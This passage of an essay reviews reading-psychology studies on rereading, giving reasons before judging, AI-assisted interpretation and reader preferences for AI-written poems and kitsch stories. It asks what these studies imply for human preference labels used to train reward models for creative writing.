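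A change to 5% of the words may also have been too weak, so in the second experiment Kuijpers and Hakemulder altered the style throughout. They targeted foregrounding, which is wording or narration that departs from ordinary usage and draws attention to itself. Researchers usually also count parallelism, such as repeated sounds or sentence patterns, as foregrounding, as van Peer, Sopčák and colleagues do in *Foregrounding*. Miall and Kuiken (1994), in *Foregrounding, Defamiliarization, and Affect*, found that people read the foregrounded parts of a short story more slowly and rated them as more striking.

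The text was the opening of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, whose narrator starts to say when he was born, breaks off, corrects himself and scolds himself for being vague. The plain version states the date and place in one sentence. Two raters counted the foregrounded, or unusual, features of each version, and the plain one had about a third as many in grammar and meaning.

Fifty-one book club members read one version or the other, and this time appreciation rose significantly, but by about the same amount for both. The original went from 4.19 to 4.60 and the plain version from 4.15 to 4.57. A uniform shift like this leaves preference labels unchanged, and a developer comparing the averages would see a near tie at either reading.

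In the third experiment, 49 friends and relatives of students read Ambrose Bierce's "An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge". Neither version's ratings rose noticeably after the second reading. Readers rated the plain version higher on average both times.

The ratings from the two research teams become easier to compare if the Canadian totals are divided by three, to give an average per question. A positive number below means that the more literary text was ahead:

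| Study and comparison | Lead of the more literary text, first reading | Lead, second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues: Borges against the crime story | −0.47 | +0.18 |
| Dixon and colleagues: Borges with doubts against Borges without | −0.38 | +0.05 |
| Kuijpers and Hakemulder: Borges with doubts against Borges without, reread at once | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| Kuijpers and Hakemulder: the same, reread after a week | +0.15 | +0.12 |
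| Kuijpers and Hakemulder: Rushdie against the plain version | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Kuijpers and Hakemulder: Bierce against the plain version | −0.43 | −0.29 |

After rereading, the more literary text's ratings overtake the other's only in the Canadian data. Ratings from the Dutch students who reread Borges at once moved in the opposite direction. Most of the differences between the texts, and most of the changes in those differences, are small enough to be due to chance. The two teams also asked different questions. For example, the Dutch team asked how exciting the story was, a rating that could fall once readers knew the ending, and did not ask whether they would recommend it.

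### Poems and short passages

Earlier experiments gave more support to the idea that unusual writing improves on rereading. Kuijpers and Hakemulder describe an experiment, published by Hakemulder in 2004, in which people read either a poem by Vladimir Nabokov or a version of it in ordinary language. Appreciation rose on the second reading only for the original. They report the same pattern in a 2007 study of lines of poetry that varied in complexity, and in a 2008 study in which people watched scenes from conventional and unconventional films of Shakespeare's plays.

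In *What Is the Difference?*, Xue, Jacobs and Lüdtke (2020) expected a similar rise when they tracked the eye movements of 25 native English speakers reading two Shakespeare sonnets. Each person read a sonnet, answered questions, paraphrased the poem aloud line by line, then reread it and answered the same questions. On the second reading, people spent about a third less time on each word, mostly because they went back to words less often. They also understood the poems better, identifying the main topic correctly in 42 of 50 cases, up from 30.

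Their liking changed less, rising from 3.32 to 3.52 on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Sonnet 66 rose from 2.76 to 3.12, while Sonnet 27 barely changed, from 3.88 to 3.92. The rise for Sonnet 66 was only just significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of two separate tests. Since everyone rated both sonnets, the sonnets' scores are easier to compare than those of the Borges and crime stories. Sonnet 27 had the higher average both times, by 1.12 at first and by 0.80 after rereading.

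However, participants' ratings of their willingness to read the poems again fell from 3.78 to 3.18. Xue and colleagues had expected this because people would be tired by then. People liked the sonnets at least as much as before, so a company that treated the wish to reread as a sign of quality would have wrongly concluded that the poems had got worse.

Van Peer and Chesnokova (2018), in *Reading and Rereading*, had readers compare a popular romance with two classics, using passages of just over a hundred words from Lee Stafford's *When Love Awakes*, Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. They predicted that ratings would rise on rereading for the classics and fall for the romance. In the Austen passage, they changed Darcy and Elizabeth to Robert and Julia, which should have made it harder for readers to recognise the book and rate it highly for its reputation.

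In Kyiv, 55 people, mostly master's students of English or translation, read the passages in English and reread them after several hours and again after two days. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the texts at any reading. In Flanders, 39 people with an average age over 60 read Dutch versions and reread them after two hours and again after a week. On the second reading, they rated the two classics significantly higher than the romance on all three questions, the same ones Dixon and colleagues had used.

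Van Peer and Chesnokova point out that no single text's rating changed significantly from one reading to another, although this result looks like the predicted effect. A difference can be significant at one reading and not at the next even if it has changed very little. By the third reading, the average rating for the romance had dropped markedly, but the averages for Austen and Woolf had fallen too. The passages were also too short to contain a plot twist or an unreliable narrator, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when people reread a whole story.

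### Noticing technique and understanding the story

Dixon and colleagues considered whether Borges's story was just harder to follow at first. They thought this unlikely, partly because the translation seemed about as readable as the crime story. Their main argument was that removing the narrator's doubts had made the extra gain disappear among frequent readers, which general difficulty could not explain. This argument would be stronger if removing the doubts had lowered the second rating, but it seems to have raised the first instead. That would happen if the doubts confused or annoyed people until they had read to the end.

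Technique and comprehension are hard to separate in a story like this. A reader who realises why the narrator says "perhaps" has both noticed a literary device and understood the story better. The Rushdie experiment separates the two better because its plain version kept the events and changed the style. If the gain on rereading came mainly from late appreciation of style, the original should have gained more than the plain version, but it did not.

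Kuijpers and Hakemulder conclude that appreciation is more closely related to how well people feel they understand a text. In each of their experiments, each extra point of perceived comprehension was associated with roughly 0.4 to 0.5 extra points of appreciation. The Borges experiment fits this fairly well. Readers who reread the story immediately felt they understood it better and liked it somewhat more, while those who reread it after a week gained little or nothing on either measure.

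The other two experiments fit less well. Readers of Bierce's original rated their understanding 0.56 points higher the second time, but their appreciation rose by only 0.06. Readers of Rushdie's original rated their understanding 0.78 points higher and readers of the plain version 0.27, yet appreciation rose equally in both groups. The overall association may come partly from differences between people. Someone who finds a story clear may like it more at both readings, which would link the two measures even if neither changed. Kuijpers and Hakemulder avoid claiming that comprehension causes appreciation, and liking a story could also make people more confident that they have understood it.

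Comprehension could still matter a great deal for a developer, because if difficulty lowers the first rating and rereading removes some of it, first reactions favour easy writing. Sonnet 66, which uses longer and rarer words than Sonnet 27, was the one whose rating rose on rereading, although Sonnet 27 may have had little room to rise. This bias might also help explain why readers have preferred easy AI-written poems to harder ones at a single sitting.

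Some evidence suggests that deviant language has mixed effects on a first reading. In *Literariness in Readers' Experience*, van Peer and Chesnokova (2017) had 206 students and staff in Kyiv read one of three versions of a poem by e e cummings. The original begins "anyone lived in a pretty how town", which became "Someone lived in a pretty old town" in the version without deviations. The original had a higher average rating for aesthetic structure (4.07 against 3.51), but the version without deviations had a higher average for emotion (3.22 against 2.91). The difference in emotion was clearest between the two altered versions, so it is weak evidence against the original. Most participants were also reading in a foreign language. Nobody read the poem twice, so the study doesn't show whether the original's emotion rating would have caught up on a second reading.

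Readers' ratings of a hard text do not necessarily rise on rereading. The Rushdie opening was much harder than its plain version, with perceived comprehension of 3.78 against 5.33 at the first reading, but the book-club members liked both about equally from the start. People who join book clubs may enjoy working at a text, and a developer who recruited them would get different first reactions from one who recruited the general public.

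### Familiarity

People often come to like things simply because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Kuijpers and Hakemulder discuss this effect and the related idea that people enjoy what they can process easily. Familiarity might explain a rise in everyone's ratings, but it cannot by itself explain why "Emma Zunz" gained more than the crime story, since both groups of students read their story twice.

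Familiarity matters more if it helps some works and harms others. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* with landscapes by the English Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom critics have accused of producing kitsch. The University of Leeds reported in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that, after more exposure, people liked the Kinkade paintings less and the Millais paintings more.

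This fits Hume's prediction about showy work, but whether such a change would reverse a preference depends on how much people liked each painter at first. If they already preferred Millais, greater exposure only widened his lead. Two painters are also a small basis for a claim about good and bad art, because their work differs in many ways besides quality. Rereading a story is also different from looking at a picture repeatedly.

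Meskin and colleagues later had difficulty choosing paintings for follow-up experiments. They considered work by Armen Eloyan, a painter whose crude use of paint had been noted by critics, but they came to like the pictures and decided not to use them. They reasoned that if the paintings had been bad by their criteria, they should have liked them less over time. Choosing materials this way would make the conclusion circular. If researchers exclude a painting from the bad group because they like it more after repeated viewing, viewers are more likely to come to like the remaining paintings less, whether or not this is true of bad art in general. A developer would make the same mistake by defining good stories as those that improve on rereading and then citing the improvement as evidence that second ratings detect quality.

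### Answering the same questions twice

By the second reading, participants in most of these experiments knew what the researchers would ask. Someone who has just judged whether a story is good literature may reread it with that question in mind, and may also guess that the researchers expect her opinion to change. The students in the Canadian experiments had answered 15 questions, some in their own words, before they returned to the story, and the readers of Shakespeare had paraphrased every line. Their second ratings therefore reflect the effects of thinking and talking or writing about the text as well as the effects of rereading it.

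Kuijpers and Hakemulder included the one-week delay partly to check for this. They argued that repeated questions should have more influence when people answer them minutes apart, and they found no significant difference between the immediate and delayed groups. But the averages differed in the direction we would expect if the questions had an influence. Appreciation rose by 0.19 and 0.41 in the two groups that reread at once, and fell by 0.15 and 0.13 in the two that waited. With 97 students spread across four groups, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The figures do not show that the questions were responsible, though, because better comprehension while the story was fresh would produce the same pattern.

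The two researchers suggest having one group read a text once and another read it twice. If each group rated the text only at the end, nobody would answer the same question twice. The design would suit preference labels especially well. Researchers could give everyone two stories written for the same prompt, ask half the readers to choose one after a single reading and the other half after two, and compare the shares of readers who chose each story. They could not tell which individuals would have changed their minds, but a reward model learns from the shares.

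## Experiments in which people reflect or give reasons before judging

Most of the rereading experiments could not separate the effects of rereading from those of thinking. Other psychologists have tested thinking on its own by asking some people to analyse why they like or dislike something before they rate it, and comparing them with people who spend the same time on an unrelated task. In the best-known experiments, the people who analysed their reasons made worse judgements, which suggests that more thought does not always improve judgement.

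### Strawberry jam and university courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Each student tasted five jams. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who present the experiment as a teaching demonstration, report that experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and somewhere in the mid-forties. After tasting, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams.

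The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports an average correlation with the experts of 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among the students who had given reasons. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Wilson and Schooler's second study had 243 students choose among university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, student evaluations of the courses) than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute makes the options seem more alike. The second effect could also arise if a developer had raters score two poems for imagery, rhythm and originality before choosing between them, in which case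 the better poem might still win, but by fewer votes.

The jam experiment has a weakness that would matter less for poems. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they had to rely on memory and may have confused the flavours. The MIT Press Reader notes that five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and agreed with the experts more closely. Five people are too few to settle whether the delay mattered, but someone comparing two poems can at least reread both.

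Using experts as the standard is a bigger problem. A student who prefers the jam that experts ranked 32nd has made no mistake if she goes on enjoying it, though Hume might have accepted that standard. Wilson and several new colleagues raised this objection to the earlier work and designed their next experiment to answer it.

### Choosing a poster

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous posters. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter had told the women who gave reasons that they would not hand them in, and she threw the sheets away.

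The women rated the posters on a nine-point scale and then learned they could take one home. They chose alone, from bins of rolled-up copies, so that the experimenter could not see which one they took.

| Poster | Average rating, control group | Average rating, after giving reasons | Chosen by, control group | Chosen by, after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
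| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Giving reasons raised the ratings of all three humorous posters and lowered those of both paintings. This changes preference labels, which a uniform shift would not. In the control group, 20 of 21 women chose a painting, compared with 14 of 22 in the group that gave reasons. Most women in both groups still chose a painting, and the Monet was the favourite in both. The balloon cartoon's average rating overtook those of the cat on a rope and the Van Gogh, but more women still took home the Van Gogh than the cartoon.

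An average of 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned the women and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it now, and how much money they would want for it. Wilson and colleagues put the answers on a common scale with an average of zero. The control group scored 0.26 and the group that had given reasons scored −0.26, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

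When they chose, the women who gave reasons rated their posters slightly higher than the control group rated theirs, so their satisfaction seems to have fallen afterwards. Although they had thought more before choosing, they did not stand by their choices, so at least some of those choices were probably not considered endorsements.

Wilson and colleagues expected the regret to occur among women who chose a humorous poster because of the exercise. Those women were the least satisfied, but only six of them answered the telephone survey. Women who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied, on average, than control women who chose one. The researchers' account does not explain this difference. It could be due to chance, since the groups were so small, or analysing a picture may make it less enjoyable even when the choice stays the same.

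### How giving reasons can change liking

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. People have little direct access to the causes of their own likes and dislikes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware that something they saw or heard affected their response.
2. When someone asks for reasons, people offer what comes to mind easily, goes readily into words and sounds plausible. A woman who likes a Monet may be able to say only that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject.
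3. If those reasons point away from her first feeling, she shifts her attitude to fit them.
4. She then acts on the new attitude, for instance by taking home the cat on the rope.
5. Over the following weeks she stops thinking about her reasons when she looks at the poster. Her usual way of judging pictures returns, and she regrets the choice.

The evidence for the second and third steps is fairly good. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), but their reasons about the paintings were more balanced (1.59 against 1.20). The control group much preferred the paintings, so these reasons are unlikely to reflect what people first felt. An assistant also judged the attitude expressed in each woman's reasons, and these judgements correlated 0.93 with her ratings.

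That correlation alone isn't enough to show that the reasons changed the ratings, because it would also be high if the women had merely described a liking they already had. The same close match appeared in the jam study, and the MIT Press Reader suggests that students there may have tried to be consistent in case someone was checking. Throwing the answers away makes this less likely, but people may also want to seem consistent to themselves.

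The last step, the return of the initial feeling, has the weakest support. Nobody asked the women how much they liked the posters before they gave their reasons, so the return is an inference from what the control group liked. Wilson and colleagues say this step needs a more direct test. Researchers could have the same people rate the posters at first sight, after giving reasons, and a month later.

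Giving reasons seems to mislead people less when they know the subject. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those in the control group rated the paintings above the humorous posters on average (7.39 to 3.63), while those who gave reasons rated the posters higher (6.08 to 5.56). Women who had taken more art courses preferred the paintings both in the control group (6.25 to 4.17) and after giving reasons (6.50 to 4.97). The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of women is weak (p = 0.10), but an earlier study of political attitudes found the same pattern. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable person's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another, so whichever ones she mentions will support her first feeling.

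### Asking raters to justify a choice between two poems

Suppose poem A works through its rhythm and one unexplained image, while poem B has a regular rhyme scheme and a clear message about grief. A rater who prefers A may struggle to say why, but reasons for preferring B are easy to give. If she has to write a justification before she chooses, the mechanism predicts that she will be more likely to choose B. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to favour poems whose merits are easy to explain.

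The poster experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In the Bradley-Terry model, the control group's 20 choices to 1 in favour of paintings correspond to a reward lead of about 3.0. The 14 to 8 among students who gave reasons corresponds to a lead of about 0.6, so giving reasons reduced the lead by about 2.4. If 60 raters in 100 prefer poem A on first reaction, a shift of 2.4 against it would leave only 12 preferring it, and a shift half as large would leave 31. The size of the shift is very uncertain, since it depends heavily on the one control student who chose a humorous poster. But even a much smaller shift could reverse a close comparison.

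The effect could be weaker for poems than for posters, because a rater can quote the line she likes and most people have had some practice talking about poems at school. Raters with a literary education may resist the effect, as the women with more art training seem to have done, but that education would also give them more fluent reasons for admiring what their teachers admired.

How much easily stated reasons sway a rater also depends on what the rater is judging. Wilson and colleagues use the example of a can opener, which people probably like for the reasons they give. Some faults in a story are similar, such as the murderer's hospital alibi. The reader who noticed it can name the fault exactly, and someone else can check it.

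### Close reading with AI interpretations

Readers can also get their reasons from someone else. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on close reading, working out how the details of a text produce its meaning and effects. They recruited 405 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 400 after excluding those who finished a poem too quickly. Everyone read three poems, one each by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. For each poem, they picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice, and an element of style, and explained in two or three sentences what each contributed.

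The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. The 141 people in the control group worked alone. Another 115 saw one interpretation by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, below the poem. The remaining 144 had three GPT-4o interpretations, one visible and two available at a click. Two graders trained in English rated the quality of the explanations from 1 to 5. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much each poem resonated with them (which the researchers call appreciation), how much they enjoyed reading it, and how confident they were that they could interpret it.

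| Average score | No AI interpretation | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of interpretation (1 to 5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Appreciation (1 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.99 | 5.33 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 5.91 | 5.36 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.92 | 5.33 |

For the group with three interpretations, the last three averages combine separate figures for people who opened one, two or all three. Both kinds of help improved the explanations, though not to the level of GPT-4o's own, which the graders marked at 4.00. Only the single interpretation raised the other three ratings. On those ratings, the group with three interpretations did not differ significantly from the control group.

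Zhi and colleagues also compared "experienced" readers, who had taken at least one college-level humanities course, with "inexperienced" readers, who had not. Both groups wrote better interpretations when given either one interpretation or three. Inexperienced readers reported more appreciation, enjoyment and confidence with one interpretation, but no significant change with three. Experienced readers reported no gains on these measures, and three interpretations made them less confident. Because one college course was enough to count as experienced, these results may not hold for critics or poets.

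Participants' comments suggest why more help was less pleasant. Some felt that GPT-4o had left them nothing to add, and one called it "a threat that I had to do better than". More than half of the time, people given three interpretations did not open all of them. When they looked only at the one already on screen, they still reported less enjoyment than people given only one (5.48 against 5.91). Those who chose not to look further may have differed from the rest in other ways.

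The control group reflected too, so this experiment does not test whether reflection improves judgement. Its members wrote nine explanations without help, which may have been frustrating, and a single interpretation may have raised enjoyment simply by making the work easier. Participants rated their first impression of each poem before they started, but the main analyses compare the groups only on the later ratings.

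### Whether an assisted judgement is the reader's own

A reader might give a poem 5, read an interpretation that explains the image of a flooding creek, and raise her rating to 6. Hume welcomed such help and would see nothing wrong with this, because on his view the interpretation draws her attention to a detail in the poem. But an interpretation that treats every word as a deliberate choice also implies that the poem is good, and she may have raised her rating simply because she believed that.

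Copying is the clearest case of people giving a judgement that isn't their own. Among people who saw one interpretation, about 15% of responses matched GPT-4o's text completely, mostly because participants had pasted it. These responses received high marks for interpretation (3.56 on average), but the people who gave them reported the least enjoyment in that group (4.96). People whose responses had little overlap received lower marks (2.30) but reported much more enjoyment (6.12). Copying may have reduced enjoyment, or people who weren't enjoying the poem may have copied to finish the task quickly.

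Most people did not copy, and about half of those with AI help said they had not used it. Those who saw one interpretation and said they hadn't used it still wrote better explanations than the control group (2.19 against 1.65). Zhi and colleagues suggest that they learned from the example without realising it. The comparison is imperfect because people sorted themselves into users and non-users. If the suggestion is right, a rater's assurance that an opinion is hers alone is weak evidence that it is, as Nisbett and Wilson would lead us to expect.

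Two tests would be better evidence than her assurance. A researcher could give other readers an equally fluent interpretation in which the creek image counts as stale. If their ratings fell as much as hers rose, readers would be following the interpreter. The researcher could also ask her to reread the poem a week later without the interpretation. If she still gives it a 6 and can point to what she liked in the poem itself, it seems fair to call the judgement her own, wherever she first got the idea. Until someone runs such tests, a developer who shows raters an AI model's interpretation risks training the reward model partly on that model's preferences.

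### Waiting, and attending to the feeling itself

A developer could avoid both problems by giving raters more time. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued that people make better complex decisions after a distraction, because they keep weighing the options unconsciously. In a typical experiment, people read about four fictional cars, one attribute at a time. Some then chose immediately, some thought about the choice for a few minutes without seeing the information again, and some solved anagrams before choosing. According to the MIT Press Reader, 60% of the distracted group in an early study chose the best car, against 25% of those who deliberated, which is no better than guessing.

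Later experiments did not confirm this. In one with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated, been distracted or done neither. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports several more experiments that found no benefit from distraction, and people who chose immediately did consistently better than chance. These results give no reason to make a rater wait a few minutes, but they don't show that her first reaction to a poem is reliable either. Choosing a car from a list of attributes has little in common with judging a poem, and the delays lasted only a few minutes, whereas a line might come back to her after a day or a week. The Dutch readers of Borges showed no gain in appreciation even when they waited a week before rereading.

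Wilson and colleagues allow that a long, thorough analysis might not have the ill effects of one lasting a few minutes. Benjamin Franklin advised a friend to take this slower approach, listing the arguments for and against a decision over three or four days before deciding where the balance lay. But Wilson and colleagues also mention a study in which repeating the analysis did not seem to correct the error. People analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as after a single session.

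Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which attending to a feeling without trying to explain it did not disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing reasons did. They say that it can also strengthen the feeling. A developer could therefore ask a rater to notice how a poem makes her feel before she chooses. This probably does no harm, but if it only strengthens what she already feels, her label will seldom differ from her first reaction.

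On this evidence, a developer should not make raters justify their taste before they choose, especially raters who know little about poetry. An interpretation helps people explain a poem, and a single interpretation can help inexperienced readers enjoy it, but nobody has yet shown that it makes their judgement more accurate or lasting. The argument for asking for reasons is strongest for faults that someone can check, such as a contradiction in a plot or a wrong age in a condolence message. That argument is based on the mechanism and the can opener evidence rather than on an experiment with stories.

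## Reader studies of AI-written stories and poems

Studies that compare AI-written stories and poems with human ones mostly collect first reactions. A reader typically reads a poem or a story of a few hundred words once, rates it or picks it over another, and goes on to the next. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a reward model would learn from ordinary preference labels. People often cite them as evidence that AI writing has only superficial appeal or none, but they are poor evidence of whether readers would stand by their ratings.

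### ChatGPT's poems and the poets it imitated

The best-known of these studies used ChatGPT 3.5, a model several generations behind current ones. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had the model write short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it produced for each. In one experiment, 1,634 people, most of whom seldom read poetry, guessed whether poems were written by a human or an AI. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

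In a second experiment, 696 people rated five AI poems and five human poems on 14 qualities such as rhythm, beauty and originality. On a seven-point scale, the AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored above every human one. The AI poems' lead was largest for rhythm, and originality was the only quality on which they had no clear advantage. Some participants were told that a person had written all ten poems, some were told that a program had, and the rest were told nothing. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the last group also preferred the AI poems, so false labels do not explain the result.

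Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The AI imitation of Byron is plainly about a beautiful, sad woman, while T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", one of the human poems, compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones.

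The two researchers add that the human poems reward study in a way the AI poems may not, but they didn't test this. Participants had little time to study the poems. They earned $2.00 at a rate of $11.99 an hour, which implies about ten minutes for ten poems, or about a minute to read each poem and answer about 15 questions on it.

If readers rated the human poems lower because they were difficult, rereading should raise those ratings, but perhaps not enough. In Xue and colleagues' experiment with Shakespeare's sonnets, the larger of the two gains from rereading is about 0.5 points when converted to a seven-point scale. A gain of that size would close only half of the gap that Porter and Machery found between AI and human poems, unless readers also came to like the AI poems less.

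Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all the poems and replied to the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He found almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the 50 AI poems. One was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and nearly all the others had a regular beat and rhymed in simple patterns. Davis shows that a reader could sort the collection with about 88% accuracy by assuming that ChatGPT wrote every Shakespearean sonnet, lone couplet, and poem in four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The poems were therefore hard to tell apart only for readers who didn't know to look for these patterns.

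Rhyme may also have helped the AI poems' ratings. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* points out that rhyme is the only formal feature on the list that anyone can easily recognise. In Porter and Machery's full collection, 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human poems.

Davis nevertheless accepts their explanation of the preference. He thinks Whitman's real poem is incomparably better than the cheerful, shallow imitation, but also that preferring the imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". He suspects more accessible poets, such as Longfellow, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, would have done better than the ones in the study. If he is right, the AI poems' lead came partly from the choice of human poets.

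Davis also recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Richards gave students 13 poems without the poets' names and asked for written criticism. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, some students praised bombast by Alfred Noyes, and one reported only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. These students had thought about the poems enough to write about them, so asking readers to reflect does not by itself lead them to appreciate difficult poetry.

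Davis's list of rhyme schemes suggests that readers might come to like AI poems less even if they never reread one. A rater who sees five poems in the same pattern may find each one pleasant, but someone who has asked a chatbot for 50 poems may be tired of the pattern before she starts the next. Asking a rater to score the first poem again would detect this fatigue only if she had read many others in between.

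### Mixed results on absorption

Studies of stories disagree more about which kind readers prefer. A large recent study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, had 1,682 participants and used six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. The researchers told participants who had written the story, sometimes falsely, and participants gave higher ratings when they were told the author was human. To predict preference labels, a developer would need to know how many readers would choose the AI story in a direct comparison, and a 6% difference in average ratings doesn't show that.

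Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu found the opposite for absorption, which they measured as "transportation", the feeling of being so caught up in a story that one forgets one's surroundings. In Down To Earth, they describe using more than 2,000 participants and three ChatGPT stories based on descriptions of narratives from published studies. In three experiments, readers generally felt more transported by the human-written stories. Free Malaysia Today's *When it comes to literature, AI is still no match for humans* (2024) adds that readers found the ChatGPT stories just as interesting. The two teams used different stories and versions of ChatGPT released at different times, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

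Smaller studies can easily mislead. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, a major Italian novelist, without naming the authors. The AI stories received slightly higher ratings, and readers preferred them more often. But because two of the three stories were by AI, readers choosing a favourite at random would have picked an AI story two-thirds of the time.

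Which story scores highest can depend on what readers are asked. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) reports scores for 12 stories of about 400 words in three tones. The surreal stories scored highest for novelty, the clinical ones for adherence and the melancholic ones for resonance (5.03, against 3.54 for the clinical ones). The melancholic stories also used simpler language, which might have contributed to their emotional effect, although an ordinary adult could read all the stories. A developer who asked readers only which story moved them would train a model to favour melancholic stories.

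### Kitsch

Kitsch is a direct test case for a gap between instant appeal and lasting regard, because the usual theory is that it gains the first at the expense of the second. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) uses the philosopher Tomas Kulka's definition, which has three criteria. Kitsch depicts a subject, such as lost love or childhood innocence, that reliably stirs a stock emotion. Its style is competent and conventional, so the audience recognises the subject instantly and without effort. It adds little to what the audience already associates with the subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris but adds nothing to what she knows about the tower.

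Klinge and colleagues argue that language models write this way because of how developers train them. Predicting the next word rewards common phrases and familiar emotions. Training on human ratings then rewards whatever pleases the most raters. They also make the more contentious claim that a model has no artistic intention of its own, but their experiment doesn't depend on it.

The experiment used ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each in under 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In one of the human stories, a man drinks on a park bench and remembers drunkenly shouting for his daughter in a playground while other parents pulled their children close. In GPT-4o's version, a father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and a bottle of whiskey. It ends with him hoping he can honour her memory by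 trying to change.

In a pilot, 60 people split almost evenly over which stories were kitschier, because they meant different things by the word. So in the main study, each of the 101 participants first chose one of four definitions of kitsch. They then read five pairs of stories, without knowing who had written them, and said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The AI story received 67% of the 505 votes on enjoyment (95% confidence interval 62.6% to 71.0%).

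The definition alone made no significant difference to enjoyment. In each group, about 60% to 72% of votes favoured the AI story. The definition did matter in combination with the verdict. The last two columns below give estimates from the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for differences between participants and between pairs of stories.

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Readers | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, if they called the human story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, if they called the AI story kitschier |
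|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on stock emotions | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to grasp at once | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Readers who chose either of the first two definitions, which match Kulka's, usually recognised the AI story as the kitschier one and tended to enjoy it more when they did. For readers who equated kitsch with bad art, calling a story kitsch was nearly the same as rejecting it. This result follows partly from the definition they chose, which listed "not fun to read" as a sign of kitsch.

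In the Bradley-Terry model, 67% of votes corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.7. Suppose a generator produced stories like GPT-4o's and stories like the competition winners equally often. Training on these votes with an optimisation strength (β) of 5 would raise the share of GPT-4o-like stories from 50% to about 97%.

### Whether the appeal of kitsch lasts

If a story delivers its emotion at once and adds nothing to what the reader already knows, Kulka's criteria imply that a second reading will offer nothing new. Its depth of appreciation should then be close to zero or negative. An odder story might gain from rereading. Klinge and colleagues say that AI prose may be unable to reward sustained engagement, but their study was not designed to test this hypothesis.

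Their participants judged each pair once. They were instructed to "answer spontaneously" and told they could vote before finishing the stories. The survey took 22 minutes on average. The ten stories total 4,500 to 5,000 words, so anyone who read them in full in that time had to read more than 200 words a minute, with hardly any time to reread.

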